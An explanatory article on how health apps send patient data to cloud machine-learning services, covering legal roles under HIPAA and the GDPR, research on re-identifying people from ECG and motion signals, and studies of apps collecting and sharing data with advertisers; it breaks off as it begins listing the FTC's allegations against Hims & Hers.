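# Privacy and data governance in health apps that send patient data to cloud machine learning

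## How does patient data travel from a health app to a cloud model?

A health app is software on a phone, wearable or website that collects or uses information about a person's health. Some apps count steps or log sleep, while others read heart signals, store laboratory results or send a patient's measurements to a hospital. Many do little of the analysis on the phone. They send the data over the internet to cloud servers, which are computers in a data centre that the app's maker usually rents from another company. A machine-learning model there turns the data into a result, such as a sleep score or a warning about heart rhythm.

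Patient privacy depends on who receives the data, what each recipient may do with them and how long copies remain. Data governance is the set of laws, contracts and company rules that settle those questions. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, binds most health providers, insurers and their contractors, but not most consumer apps. The GDPR, the European Union's general data-protection law, covers any information about an identifiable living person, including coded or encrypted data that someone could still trace back to them, according to the European Commission's *Application of the GDPR*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that HIPAA doesn't cover under the FTC Act and the Health Breach Notification Rule, two of the laws that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) points app developers to.

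### The wristband and its recording

One example is a wristband and phone app that look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers that lets blood slow down and clot, raising the risk of stroke. Day and night, the band records pulse waves with a light sensor, which detects the change in volume as small blood vessels widen and narrow with each heartbeat, as Google describes in *New Fitbit feature makes AFib detection more accessible*. When the wearer touches its metal frame, the band also records a 30-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical signal. It does so because, under the *2026 Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society (APHRS) Guidelines (Part I)* (2026), a physician can diagnose atrial fibrillation in screening from a single-lead ECG, the simple kind a wearable can take, but a pulse reading needs an ECG to confirm it.

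The app sends both readings to a cloud model, which labels the rhythm as normal or as possible atrial fibrillation. This band is invented, but products close to it are on sale. One recording passes through these hands:

| Where the recording is | Who holds it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband | The wearer | The wearer, through the paired phone |
| Phone | The wearer | The wearer, the maker's app, and any other app the wearer has allowed |
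| App maker's server | The maker | The maker's software and authorised staff |
| Rented cloud storage | The host, for the maker | The maker, and the host too if it has the decryption key |
| Model at work | The host's machine, running the maker's software | The maker, and in principle the host, while the data sit unencrypted in memory |
| Returned result | The phone and the maker's server | The wearer, the maker, and any clinician who has access |
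| Retained copy | The maker, on the host's storage | The maker's staff, and any researchers or contractors it admits |

### From the wrist to the phone

Google's irregular-rhythm feature for Fitbit trackers and Pixel watches works much like the pulse-wave half of the example. According to Google, the device collects pulse data while the wearer is still or asleep, stores them for seven days and sends them to the phone app when it syncs. The software then measures the time between beats in milliseconds, looks for irregularity and sends a notification only after several irregular readings. The feature does not work in real time, and if the wearer goes more than a week without syncing, the device may delete older readings before they are analyzed. Google does not specify on its help page whether the phone or a server runs the analysis, so users cannot tell from the page how far their pulse data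 travel.

On the phone, the operating system's rules govern how the recording can be shared. In *On the evolution of security and privacy in Android health APIs*, Pérez-Fuente, Martínez-González and Bustos-Jiménez (2026) compared the three interfaces through which Android apps have handled health data. The oldest gives an app direct access to the body sensors under one broad permission and stores nothing. Google Fit, which Google is retiring in 2026, stores data in Google's cloud. Health Connect, part of the operating system since Android 14, stores data on the phone and asks the user to allow each type separately, so an app may see heart rate but not blood glucose. The researchers loaded Health Connect with synthetic records and found them in plain text in its internal database. Android stops other apps from opening that database, but someone with deep technical access to the phone could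 read it.

Health Connect controls whether an app can read a wearer's data, such as heart rhythm, but once the wearer allows it, the app can upload the data, and what happens next depends on the app's maker. Pérez-Fuente and colleagues therefore excluded from their comparison purpose limitation, the rule that a company should use data only for its stated purpose.

### The maker's server and the rented host

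The recording reaches the maker's server linked to an account, along with other information about the user. According to Google's *FAQs on privacy* (2026), this information includes height, weight, sex, internet address, device identifiers and, if the user allows it, precise location for its Google Health app. People as well as software may read some of it. Google lets trained reviewers see a user's conversations with its AI health coach when the user sends feedback about a conversation or has separately agreed to research use. A reviewer who handles feedback may also open the health data and activity logs connected with that conversation.

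Most makers run these systems on another company's machines. European law classifies the two companies by who makes the decisions. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data only on the controller's behalf. The European Commission lists cloud storage as a typical processor's job. In the wristband example, the maker is the controller and the cloud host is its processor. The host needs the controller's written authorisation to bring in another company, called a sub-processor, according to *Data controller or data processor* by the European Data Protection Board, the EU body that oversees consistent use of the GDPR. The contract must also require the host to delete or return the data when the service ends, as the controller chooses.

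A company's legal role depends on what it does with the data. If the host began using the recordings for its own product, it would be deciding why and how to use them, and would become a controller for that use.

A host may be able to read recordings even if its contract forbids it. If the app maker encrypts the files and keeps the key, the host can store them but not read them. An ordinary rhythm model needs unencrypted data, however, so the server must decrypt each recording before the model can use it, which puts readable health data in the memory of the host's machine.

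### Inference, training and the copy that stays

When the recording reaches the model, the software cleans the signal, cuts it into pieces of a fixed length and feeds in the numbers. The model returns a score, and the maker's software turns any score above a chosen threshold into a warning. Running a trained model on new data in this way is called inference. The result goes back through the maker's server to the phone. It is a new piece of health data, and it reveals more than the signal because few people could interpret a file of beat intervals, but anyone can understand "possible atrial fibrillation".

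Training produces the model. Engineers run many labeled recordings through it, compare its output with the labels, and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it responds, until it makes fewer mistakes. Inference doesn't change the parameters, so if the maker deletes a recording afterward, along with any logs and the result, nothing of it remains in the model. A recording used in training helps set the parameters, so traces of it can remain in the model even after the file is deleted.

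In *Creation of an mHealth Infrastructure*, Sparrock, Vidrine and colleagues (2026) separate training from inference in their plan for a study of 90 cancer patients who smoke. The patients will wear wrist sensors for six months, and the researchers will use the sensor data, medical records and questionnaires to try to predict who quits and who relapses. They will train models on 70% of the participants and check them on the other 30%. The trained model can run on a phone because inference takes much less computing power than training.

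The maker's retention rules determine what happens to the wristband recording after the result is sent back. Google keeps a user's health and wellness data until the user deletes them or leaves the service. If the user has also agreed to take part in research, Google removes names, email addresses and other direct identifiers, and may then use sensor readings, imported medical records and conversations with the coach to develop new products, which includes training AI models.

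The primary use of the recording is the one the band collected it for, which is checking the wearer's own heart rhythm. Research, advertising and training a later model are secondary uses. The EU's new regulation on health records makes the same distinction, and the European Parliament's *European Health Data Space* summary lists research, innovation, policy-making and official statistics among the secondary uses. The distinction is less clear in commercial apps. Google asks for separate consent before using data for research, but it treats aggregating data to improve its algorithms as an ordinary part of running and improving the service. A company that retrains its rhythm detector on customers' pulse waves could describe the work as either research or service improvement.

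### Run for a hospital or sold to consumers

The same band, app and server can be used under two different arrangements. If a cardiology department gives the band to its patients, the hospital decides what data to collect and why, so it is the controller, the app's maker is its processor and the cloud host is a sub-processor. If a person buys the band in a shop, the app's maker decides this, so it is the controller.

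*Initial experience with a virtual atrial fibrillation clinic after pulmonary vein isolation* describes a working version of the hospital arrangement. Its patients had been treated for atrial fibrillation with a procedure that isolates the veins coming from the lungs. When they felt symptoms, they measured their pulse with a smartphone app, which classed the rhythm as regular or irregular. The app uploaded each result to a server that the cardiologists treating them could open from the hospital's electronic record to see measurements, rhythm labels and symptoms on one timeline.

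In the United States, whether HIPAA applies to an app developer depends on whom the developer works for. HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016) describes six cases. In one, a doctor recommends a diet app and the patient uses it to send the doctor a summary. HIPAA does not bind the developer, because the doctor did not hire it. If the provider contracts with the developer to monitor patients, the developer becomes a "business associate", HIPAA's term for a contractor that handles identifiable health information for a provider or insurer. A developer that supplies one version of its app through a health plan and sells another directly to consumers is a business associate only for the first, provided it keeps the two sets of data apart. A cloud host's status depends on its customer's. According to HHS, a host that stores records for a hospital is a business associate even if the records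 are encrypted and it has no key.

### Why makers choose the cloud

Engineers usually cite computing power as the reason for sending data to the cloud. Sparrock and colleagues note that a cloud server has graphics processors and can run complex models without modification, whereas a phone needs lighter methods. They list delay and privacy as the cloud's main drawbacks, and they prefer to run their own app's model on the phone. App makers can therefore choose between the cloud and the phone, at least for some tasks.

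A cloud model is also easier to update. Google's irregular-rhythm feature works on 18 models of watch and tracker, from the Fitbit Charge 3 to the Pixel Watch 5, and each has its own minimum firmware version. A maker that keeps its model on a server can replace it once for everybody, without waiting for owners to update their devices.

Another reason to send data to the cloud is to learn across patients. Atrial fibrillation is uncommon in the general population, and a model can't learn what it looks like in other people from one wearer's data. In Google's validation study, 4,728 of 455,699 participants (about 1%) received an irregular-rhythm notification. Pooling everyone's recordings on one server is the simplest way to collect enough rare cases.

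Recordings also have to leave the device for clinical review, because automatic labels are often wrong when most of the people tested are healthy. The Asia Pacific guidelines give figures for a handheld ECG device from STROKESTOP, a Swedish screening study. Its algorithm detected 98% of atrial fibrillation and correctly identified 88% of normal readings, but only 2.8% of its positive results were correct. A clinician has to check the positive results to find the roughly 97% that are wrong.

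Patients benefit when the software finds atrial fibrillation, a condition many of them cannot feel. In Google's study, 1,057 of the people who received a notification later wore an ECG patch for a week and returned usable data, and 32.2% of them had atrial fibrillation. The pulse software flagged 225 people while they wore the patch, and the patch detected atrial fibrillation at about the same time in 221 of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Atrial Fibrillation* reports similar results from the Apple Heart Study, in which 34% of those who went on to further testing had the condition and ECGs confirmed 84% of the irregular-pulse notifications. These are good results for a wristband, but fewer than a quarter of the people Google notified returned a usable patch. Only people who were notified received a patch, so the study cannot show how many cases the software missed. Neither study tested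 whether the analysis had to happen in the cloud.

### When the app is an AI assistant

Unlike the wristband, which collects one kind of signal for one purpose, general AI assistants now take in whole medical histories. OpenAI introduced a health feature for ChatGPT to a small group of users on 7 January 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026) and opened it to adults across the United States in July. Users can connect Apple Health, which gathers readings from wearables, and records from US hospital systems. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. OpenAI's January figures implied about 200 million, a quarter of 800 million regular users. Most of these people may never connect a record.

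The data takes a longer path here than in the wristband's case. For the January launch, OpenAI relied on b.well Connected Health, whose network reaches more than 2.2 million US providers and 320 health plans, laboratories and other sources, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*. The user logs in to a patient portal and authorises access. B.well's software then fetches the records, reconciles and summarises them in a 13-step process, and prepares them for the model. Because its systems must be able to read the records to do this, b.well also handles the data unencrypted.

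OpenAI first created a separate space for health in ChatGPT, but found that more than 70% of its testers' health conversations happened outside it. ChatGPT can now draw on connected health records in any conversation if the user gives permission. OpenAI says it does not train its foundation models on these records or use them to target advertising.

Function, which sells laboratory testing, released a similar connector in August that lets its members bring more than 160 lab results and their clinicians' notes into ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity (Pennic, 2026, *Function Launches Health Data Connector for ChatGPT, Claude, and Perplexity*). In September, OpenAI began letting healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*), and clinicians can now query a patient's chart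 within ChatGPT (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT*). The same laboratory result can therefore reach OpenAI's systems twice, once from the patient and once from the hospital. By HHS's reasoning, HIPAA would cover the hospital's copy but not the patient's.

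## Can sensor and clinical data be traced to a person after names are removed?

Before Google uses customers' health data for research, it removes direct identifiers, which are details, such as names, that identify a person on their own. Hospitals and research databases do much the same before they share records. The remaining data can still identify a person, because someone with another file that includes names can look for matching entries. Privacy researchers call this a linkage attack.

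The law treats pseudonymised and anonymous data differently. In pseudonymised data, a code replaces the name, and whoever holds the key can still link the record to the person. Data are anonymous only when nobody can reasonably make that link. If the maker of the wristband replaces each customer's name with a random number and keeps the list matching them, it has pseudonymised the recordings. Deleting the list would not necessarily make the recordings anonymous, because the heartbeat may identify the customer.

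### Ordinary facts that identify in combination

Date of birth, sex and postal code are quasi-identifiers. Many people share any one of them, but few share all three. How far these facts narrow down a person's identity can be measured in bits. Each bit halves the group of possible people, as the answer to a yes-or-no question can, so singling out one of 340 million Americans takes about 28.3 bits.

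A date of birth is one of about 29,200 days in an 80-year span, which gives about 14.8 bits of information. Sex gives 1 bit. The United States has roughly 33,000 postal-code areas, so a five-digit ZIP code gives up to 15 bits. The total is up to 30.8 bits, 2.5 more than an attacker needs to single out one person among 340 million. There are nearly 2 billion possible combinations, so most people would have one to themselves.

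Real populations are less evenly spread, and a ZIP code in a crowded city gives fewer than 15 bits of identifying information. HHS cites an estimate that full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together are unique for over 50% of US residents. Year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code give only about 17 bits, which leaves about 2,400 people in an average group. HHS puts the share of residents with a unique combination of these less precise facts at about 0.04%.

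An attacker needs less information to identify someone in a smaller group. Someone who knows that a neighbour took part in a study of 5,000 people needs only 12.3 bits of information to find the neighbour's record. Clinical records contain plenty of identifying detail because they list operations, admissions and test results in order. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) describes three main routes to re-identifying patients: unique sequences of events, identifiers missed during removal, and codes that an attacker has broken.

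One standard defence, k-anonymity, makes quasi-identifiers less precise or removes them until every record matches at least k people. In HHS's example, ages 15 and 21 both become "under 30", and the last digit of the ZIP code and the sex column are removed, so each row matches at least one other. This works for a table with four columns, but a wrist sensor that takes 25 readings a second along three axes produces about 6.5 million numbers a day. Blurring them until two people's days look the same would destroy most of the information researchers want.

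### Signals that work like fingerprints

A signal can identify someone if it differs between people and stays much the same in one person. In an early test using daily activity, *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) took records of 14,451 people who had worn a motion sensor on the hip for a week in a US government health survey between 2003 and 2006. They added up each person's movement in 20-minute blocks and trained software on the Monday-to-Wednesday data together with six facts (age, sex, education, income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth). They then tested whether it could match the Thursday and Friday data to the right record number. In the 2003–2004 survey, it correctly matched 94.9% of 4,720 adults and 87.4% of 2,427 children.

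Most of that success came from the six facts, which by themselves identified about 81% of the adults. Activity data alone identified about 6%, which is far above the 0.02% expected from guessing but still a small share. Activity data combined with only age and sex identified 32%. The test was also easier than a real attack, since both halves of each person's data came from the same week and the same device.

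Raw wrist motion is much more revealing than 20-minute totals. For *WristPrint*, Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues (2021) had 353 employees wear a wrist sensor daily for ten weeks. They built a model that could match data to a person or detect that the person was not in the database. One day of data carried an average re-identification risk of 96%, a score that counts both correct matches and correct rejections. People were easiest to identify when exercising and hardest to identify when sitting still. The researchers estimated that data from walking alone carries 56 bits of identifying information, about twice what is needed to single out one American. That figure is an extrapolation, since 8.5 bits are enough to tell the study's 353 participants apart.

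Small samples are a weakness of this literature. Managed Healthcare Executive's *De-identified studies are not as anonymous as some may think* describes a 2023 systematic review of wearables in which correct identification rates ranged from 86% to 100%. Most of the studies reviewed had fewer than 100 participants, but the four larger ones had similar results.

*Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) points out that the US National Institutes of Health has required the researchers it funds to plan for data sharing since 2023 but has given no guidance on raw motion signals, although one earlier system recognised people from fewer than ten steps. Some research teams have set their own rules. *A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson's disease* describes recordings from one team that publishes group-level data openly but releases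 wrist recordings only on application.

The largest recent test, *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data* (Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues, 2025), used 864,283 ECGs from 72,455 patients at a Boston hospital. The researchers trained a neural network to turn a typical heartbeat from each ECG into 128 numbers, so that ECGs from the same patient produce similar numbers and ECGs from different patients produce dissimilar ones. They then gave the network one ECG from a known patient and had it pick the closest match from an unnamed set that held exactly one other ECG from that patient.

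| ECGs in the unnamed set | Success by guessing | ECG alone | ECG plus sex and age to the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 79.2% | 91.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 62.6% | 78.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 45.0% | 60.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 40.0% | 54.7% |

In sets of 1,000 records, the network also marked 29% of its picks as highly certain, and 98.7% of those were correct, so an attacker could keep only those matches. However, the right record was always in the set, and a real attacker would not know whether it was. The results also don't carry over directly to a wristband, because the patients had 12-lead hospital ECGs and the researchers left single-lead recordings like the band's for future work. In sets of 1,000, the network correctly matched 54.2% of people with atrial fibrillation, compared with 72.5% of people with normal ECGs.

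In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) did not assume that everyone an attacker looks for is in the dataset. They pooled ECGs from about 109 people in five public datasets and reported 85% accuracy overall, but 74% for an attacker with only partial knowledge. At their preferred setting, the software wrongly matched 15.6% of people who were not in the database to someone who was, and missed 12.8% of the people who were in it. At those error rates, if an attacker had named ECGs from 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the unnamed dataset, the software would flag about 87 of the 100, along with about 1,540 people who were not in it. The attacker's data in this experiment also came from the same datasets as the targets, which probably made the attack look more accurate.

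There is less evidence on pulse waves. *Know Me by My Pulse* (2025) tests the wrist pulse as a way to verify a user's identity continuously. The paper describes its data as anonymised because personal details were replaced with random codes, even though its premise is that the pulse identifies its owner. The stable shape of an ECG also matters for privacy after a model has trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) examines whether an attacker can tell whose recordings were in the training data.

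### What else a signal reveals

Sometimes the attacker already knows whose signal it is. An employer that runs a wellness programme, for example, knows which worker wears which band. Removing names would make no difference in this case, and the risk is what a model can infer about the wearer. Saleheen and colleagues list earlier studies that inferred age, gender, race and job type from motion data, and others that detected smoking, drinking and pain.

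A model can identify a person's sex and roughly estimate their age from an ECG. In *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs* (2019), Attia, Friedman and colleagues reported a model that identified sex correctly in 90.4% of cases and estimated age with an average error of 6.9 years. The same group's *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm* (2019) describes a model that identified patients with atrial fibrillation from ECGs taken while their rhythm was normal, with 79.4% accuracy. A wristband recording labelled "normal" may therefore still contain signs of disease. Macierzanka and colleagues (2025) studied patients with two ECGs taken about six months apart and found that the risk of dying rose by 22% for each standard deviation of difference between the two, after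 adjustment for age and sex.

Watches and rings have detected infection and pregnancy. *Pre-symptomatic detection of COVID-19 from smartwatch data* (Mishra, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found changes in heart rate, steps or sleep in 26 of 32 infected people. *Feasibility of continuous distal body temperature for passive, early pregnancy detection* (Grant and Smarr, 2022) retrospectively analyzed ring temperatures from 30 pregnancies and found that they could have triggered an alert an average of nine days before the positive test. A 2015 system called puffMarker, which combined wrist motion with a chest sensor for breathing, detected the first cigarette of 28 out of 32 people who relapsed after quitting.

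These studies used small groups or hospital recordings, and a model with 80% accuracy will be wrong about many people when the condition is rare. These errors can also harm people, for example when an employer wrongly concludes that a worker is pregnant.

Deleting sex and age from a set of ECGs does not fully remove that information, because a model can estimate both from the trace. Those estimates can also help link an ECG to a person. Macierzanka and colleagues raised their linkage success rate in sets of 20,000 from 40.0% to 54.7% by adding true sex and age, though estimated values would presumably help less.

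### Does the attacker have a matching file?

Critics of this research argue that it assumes the hardest part of the attack is already done. HHS sets three conditions for linkage: the data must be distinctive, the attacker must have another source that contains names, and there must be a way to link the two. The experiments assume the second condition is met. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* (2025) calls such results "pseudo-reidentification" because the ECG studies used public databases that contain no identities to recover. Ordinary facts can also pose less risk than their bit counts suggest if a team chooses them carefully. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2026) reports that only 2 of 3,662 participants in eight brain-imaging datasets were potentially identifiable from the accompanying information.

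UK Biobank, a research database on 500,000 British volunteers, defends itself with the same argument. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (2026), its chief executive told participants that in 14 years of sharing data it had seen no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified". Collins wrote that identifying a participant would require specific matching information from another source.

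Researchers accidentally published UK Biobank data online, including diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, a reporter for *The Guardian* tested whether the data could be traced to a person and located one volunteer's hospital diagnoses from her month and year of birth and details of a major operation. If the volunteers' birthdays are spread over about 30 years, month and year of birth narrow 400,000 people to roughly 1,100, so the operation only has to distinguish her from those.

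Collins replied that the volunteer had shared the information herself. Rocher and Morley answered in a 2026 editorial, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, that an employer, a former partner or a colleague could easily know the two facts without her help. The absence of known victims is also weak evidence of safety, because an intruder who succeeds has no reason to announce it. In April 2026, UK Biobank found de-identified participant data for sale on a Chinese consumer website. The site took the listings down, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

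The objection that tracing someone requires named data to match against is strongest for ECGs and wrist motion, because few people today hold someone else's named recordings. It will weaken as hospitals, app makers and AI assistants collect more of them. It is already weak for dates of birth, operations and addresses.

### When the law calls data anonymous

HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify health records. One, Safe Harbor, requires the organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifier. They include names, dates more precise than the year, places smaller than a state (apart from the first three ZIP digits in areas with more than 20,000 people), device serial numbers, "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints", and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS says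 that awareness of published re-identification studies does not by itself count as actual knowledge.

The alternative is Expert Determination, in which a person with suitable statistical training concludes and documents that the anticipated recipient has only a "very small" chance of identifying anyone. HHS does not set a number for "very small" or an expiry date for the determination, though some experts limit their approvals to a fixed period because technology changes. Once data are de-identified by either method, HIPAA no longer restricts their use or disclosure, and the recipient need not sign an agreement. Nebeker and colleagues want enforceable agreements that ban re-identification attempts.

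Safe Harbor is poorly suited to sensor signals. Of the six facts that Na and colleagues used, its list of identifiers includes only ages over 89. HHS's guidance names finger and voice prints but not ECGs or gait, and *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* states that ECG data do not count as protected health information. Macierzanka and colleagues conclude that ECGs should count as identifiable, especially in small research datasets. In Help Net Security's *Your heartbeat could reveal your identity, even in anonymized datasets*, Wang similarly argues that companies should treat ECGs like fingerprints. It is therefore uncertain whether Safe Harbor is enough for an organisation to share raw heart traces, and an expert's assessment would be safer.

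The GDPR has no list of identifiers to remove, and treats data as anonymous and outside the law if nobody could identify the person by "means reasonably likely" to be used, taking account of cost, time and available technology. The UK regulator applies a comparable standard. According to Rocher and Morley, it treats data as personal if someone could use public resources and standard investigative techniques to re-identify the person.

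For years lawyers disagreed about whose ability to identify people determines whether data is personal. The EU's highest court addressed this on 4 September 2025 in EDPS v SRB, a case that arose from the failure of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB had replaced names with random codes that only it could reverse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, ruled that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data.

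The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) holds that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every holder. If a recipient cannot reasonably identify the people concerned, the data may not be personal in its hands. The controller must still inform those people, because that duty arises when it collects the data, and at that point it knows who they are. The SRB therefore owed its notice whether or not Deloitte, the recipient, could identify anyone. The court sent the case back to the EU's General Court to finish. The ruling interprets the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in identical words. EU lawmakers are now considering whether to change that definition.

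Suppose the wristband maker replaces names with codes, keeps the key and sends the recordings to a research company. The recordings are still personal data for the maker, which must tell wearers about the recipient when it collects the data. Whether they are personal data for the research company depends on what other data it has. If it has only the coded recordings, they may fall outside the GDPR. If it also has named ECGs from a hospital, it could try the kind of matching that Macierzanka and colleagues tested, and a regulator could well decide that this is a means reasonably likely to be used to identify wearers. The judgment concerned written comments, and it leaves open how the test applies to a signal that can itself identify a person.

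## Do health apps collect and share more than users agreed to?

Identifying the people in a set of unnamed ECGs requires a second file that includes names. Advertising companies rarely need one, because billions of people already have accounts with them. If a health app sends one of these companies a customer's email address and the treatment the customer asked about, the company can immediately match the treatment to the customer.

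Users have few ways to find out whether a health app collects or shares more than they agreed to. Developers write the privacy summaries in Apple's and Google's app stores themselves, often without any independent check (Pérez-Fuente, Martínez-González et al., 2026, *Metadata-Based Privacy Assessment for Mobile mHealth*). Better evidence comes from researchers who run the apps or inspect their code, and from lawsuits in which regulators have obtained internal documents.

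### A test of 10,688 Android apps

In *Bad Diagnosis*, Myers, De Carli and colleagues (2026) examined free health apps downloaded from Google Play between March and May 2024. They first labelled 5,000 apps by hand. Using a definition based on World Health Organization guidance, they counted an app as a health app if it monitored the body, helped manage a disease or medication, or connected patients with clinicians. They then trained a language model on those labels and used it to identify 10,688 health apps from 500,000 app descriptions.

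Myers and colleagues chose what to test using LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy risks in software that dates from 2011. Its name combines the initials of seven threats: linking (connecting separate pieces of data about a person), identifying (working out who the person is), non-repudiation (being able to prove that someone did something), detecting (learning that someone is involved, for instance as a patient), data disclosure (collecting, keeping or sharing too much), unawareness (failing to inform people or give them a say) and non-compliance (departing from laws or standards). They kept only problems that can occur when someone installs and first opens an app and that software can measure across thousands of apps, which left three threats.

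| Threat | How the team measured it | Apps tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained permissions | Compared the permissions an app requests with those a language model expected from its store description | 10,036 | 6,936 (69%) requested at least one extra |
| No consent form | Captured the screen 12 seconds after launch and searched it for consent wording | 3,599 | 3,346 (93%) showed none |
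| Collection beyond the form | Compared the identifiers mentioned in the form with those in the app's network traffic and logs | 253 | 18 (7%, or 1 in 14) collected one that the form left out |

The team ran the consent and collection tests on three phones. Software captured each app's first screen, then tapped through the app for 150 seconds and granted every permission the app requested, while another program decrypted and recorded the traffic. The team looked for nine identifiers, including the user's email address, the phone's serial number and Google's advertising ID, a resettable number that lets advertisers recognise one device across many apps.

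### Testing the 69% and the 93%

An app may request a permission and never use it, and Android lets users refuse access to location, the camera or the microphone. The comparison also relies on store descriptions, which are marketing copy and may leave out ordinary functions. For example, one app the team cites as overreach is a fitness tracker with over 163 million downloads that requests call logs and contacts. But companion apps for watches often show incoming calls on the wrist, and another app in the same sample advertises this feature.

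Some of the more specific figures are probably too high. Myers and colleagues report that 52.9% of apps request location without justification, but their table lists 10,914 location requests from 10,036 apps. They therefore seem to have counted permissions, so an app that asks for both precise and approximate location counts twice. Popular apps also had fewer unexplained permissions, with an average of 1.24 for those with over a million installs and 2.79 for those with fewer than 10,000. The top 5% of apps account for 92% of downloads, so most people's apps are closer to the lower figure.

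The sample may also include apps that have little to do with health. The sorting model was right 94.6% of the time on the hand-labelled apps, but 29% of those were health apps, whereas the model labelled only about 2% of the 500,000 descriptions as health apps. If it wrongly accepted 1% of the non-health apps, nearly 5,000 of the 10,688 apps in the sample would not belong there.

The 93% figure needs the most caution because the team checked only the first screen, before anyone created an account, and many apps ask for agreement at sign-up. About two-thirds of the apps crashed or failed to run. Myers and colleagues think this makes their estimates conservative, but the estimates could instead be too high. The team used phones with Android's built-in restrictions removed, and apps with stronger security often refuse to run on such phones.

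An app that collects no data doesn't need to ask for consent. Myers and colleagues report in one passage that 249 of the 3,346 apps with no consent form collected the advertising ID, and in another that 356 did. Taking the higher count for each identifier and assuming that no app collected more than one, the team found at most just under 400 apps, or about 12%, collecting an identifier without asking first. This share is a much better measure of wrongdoing than 93%.

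A missing consent form also doesn't prove that an app broke the law, because consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. Myers and colleagues reply that regulators accept only consent for tracking people to target adverts. That is a good answer for an advertising ID used in that way, but a weaker one for data an app needs to do its job. Many of the apps may also fall outside the GDPR because they neither come from Europe nor serve people there. Others may show a form only to European users, which the team could have missed because it works at American and Canadian universities.

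The regional figures are inconclusive. Forms appear in 3.1% of European apps and 2.6% of North American ones, but the regional totals add up to 4,108 apps, more than the 3,599 that ran. The rates by popularity are also inconsistent, since all four are below 5% but the overall rate is 7%.

The 1-in-14 figure comes from 18 apps that went beyond their forms, 17 by collecting the advertising ID and one by collecting an email address. The other 235 apps with a form stayed within it, at least for these nine identifiers. Myers and colleagues conclude that developers who ask for consent generally respect it.

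None of the nine identifiers is medical data, and the study could not show whether symptoms or diagnoses leave the phone because its software never created an account. An advertising ID can still reveal something about health. If a depression app sends it to an advertising company, the company learns that the device's owner is probably interested in depression treatment, and it may later recognise the same device in a shopping app.

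### Weak protection on the way to the server

An app can also expose data that users agreed to send. Stevenson and Das (2025), in *Your Doctor is Spying on You*, scanned the code of 272 Android health apps without running them. They found 22 that would trust any security certificate. Servers use certificates to prove their identity, so these apps would also connect to an impostor, such as someone controlling a café's Wi-Fi, who could then read the traffic. Forty-two apps had a setting that allows unencrypted connections.

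A scan of this kind finds what the code permits, so it cannot show that any patient's data travelled unencrypted. Stevenson and Das nevertheless write in their conclusion that the 42 apps transmit health information unencrypted. Their finding that 73 apps send text messages without declaring the permission has a similar problem. Android blocks an app from sending texts unless it has declared that permission, so the code probably came with a borrowed software library and does nothing.

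They also analysed 2.56 million user reviews, but describe one result in two ways. The abstract and conclusion describe 553,495 reviews as citing privacy intrusions, data misuse or "operational instability". The results section classes the same reviews as complaints about "usable security", which means failed logins, freezing screens and slow performance. Only 15,176 reviews, or 0.6% of the total, raised confidentiality. The larger number reflects frustration with apps that don't work and is little evidence of concern about privacy.

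### How a treatment becomes an advertising audience

Much of the sharing happens through code that app developers did not write. A software development kit (SDK) is a ready-made component that developers add to an app, for example to count users or measure whether an advert worked. It can send what it records directly to the company that supplied it. Flo, a period and pregnancy tracker, used kits from Facebook, Google and others. According to a complaint the FTC published in 2021, when a user entered her week of pregnancy, the app recorded an event called "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN", and Facebook could tell from the name alone that she was pregnant.

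A tracking pixel is code that does the same job on a website, reporting visitors' actions, such as opening a page or submitting a form, to an advertising platform. Companies can also report those actions from their own servers, and blocking the pixel in a browser does not stop those reports. A third method, uploading a list of customers' email addresses, needs no tracking code.

The fullest public account of how these methods work together is the unredacted complaint of the FTC (2026) against Hims & Hers, a telehealth company that sells prescription drugs for conditions such as depression, hair loss and erectile dysfunction. The FTC has not proved these allegations in court. They run as follows:

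1. A customer created an account to seek treatment, or filled in a medical questionnaire.
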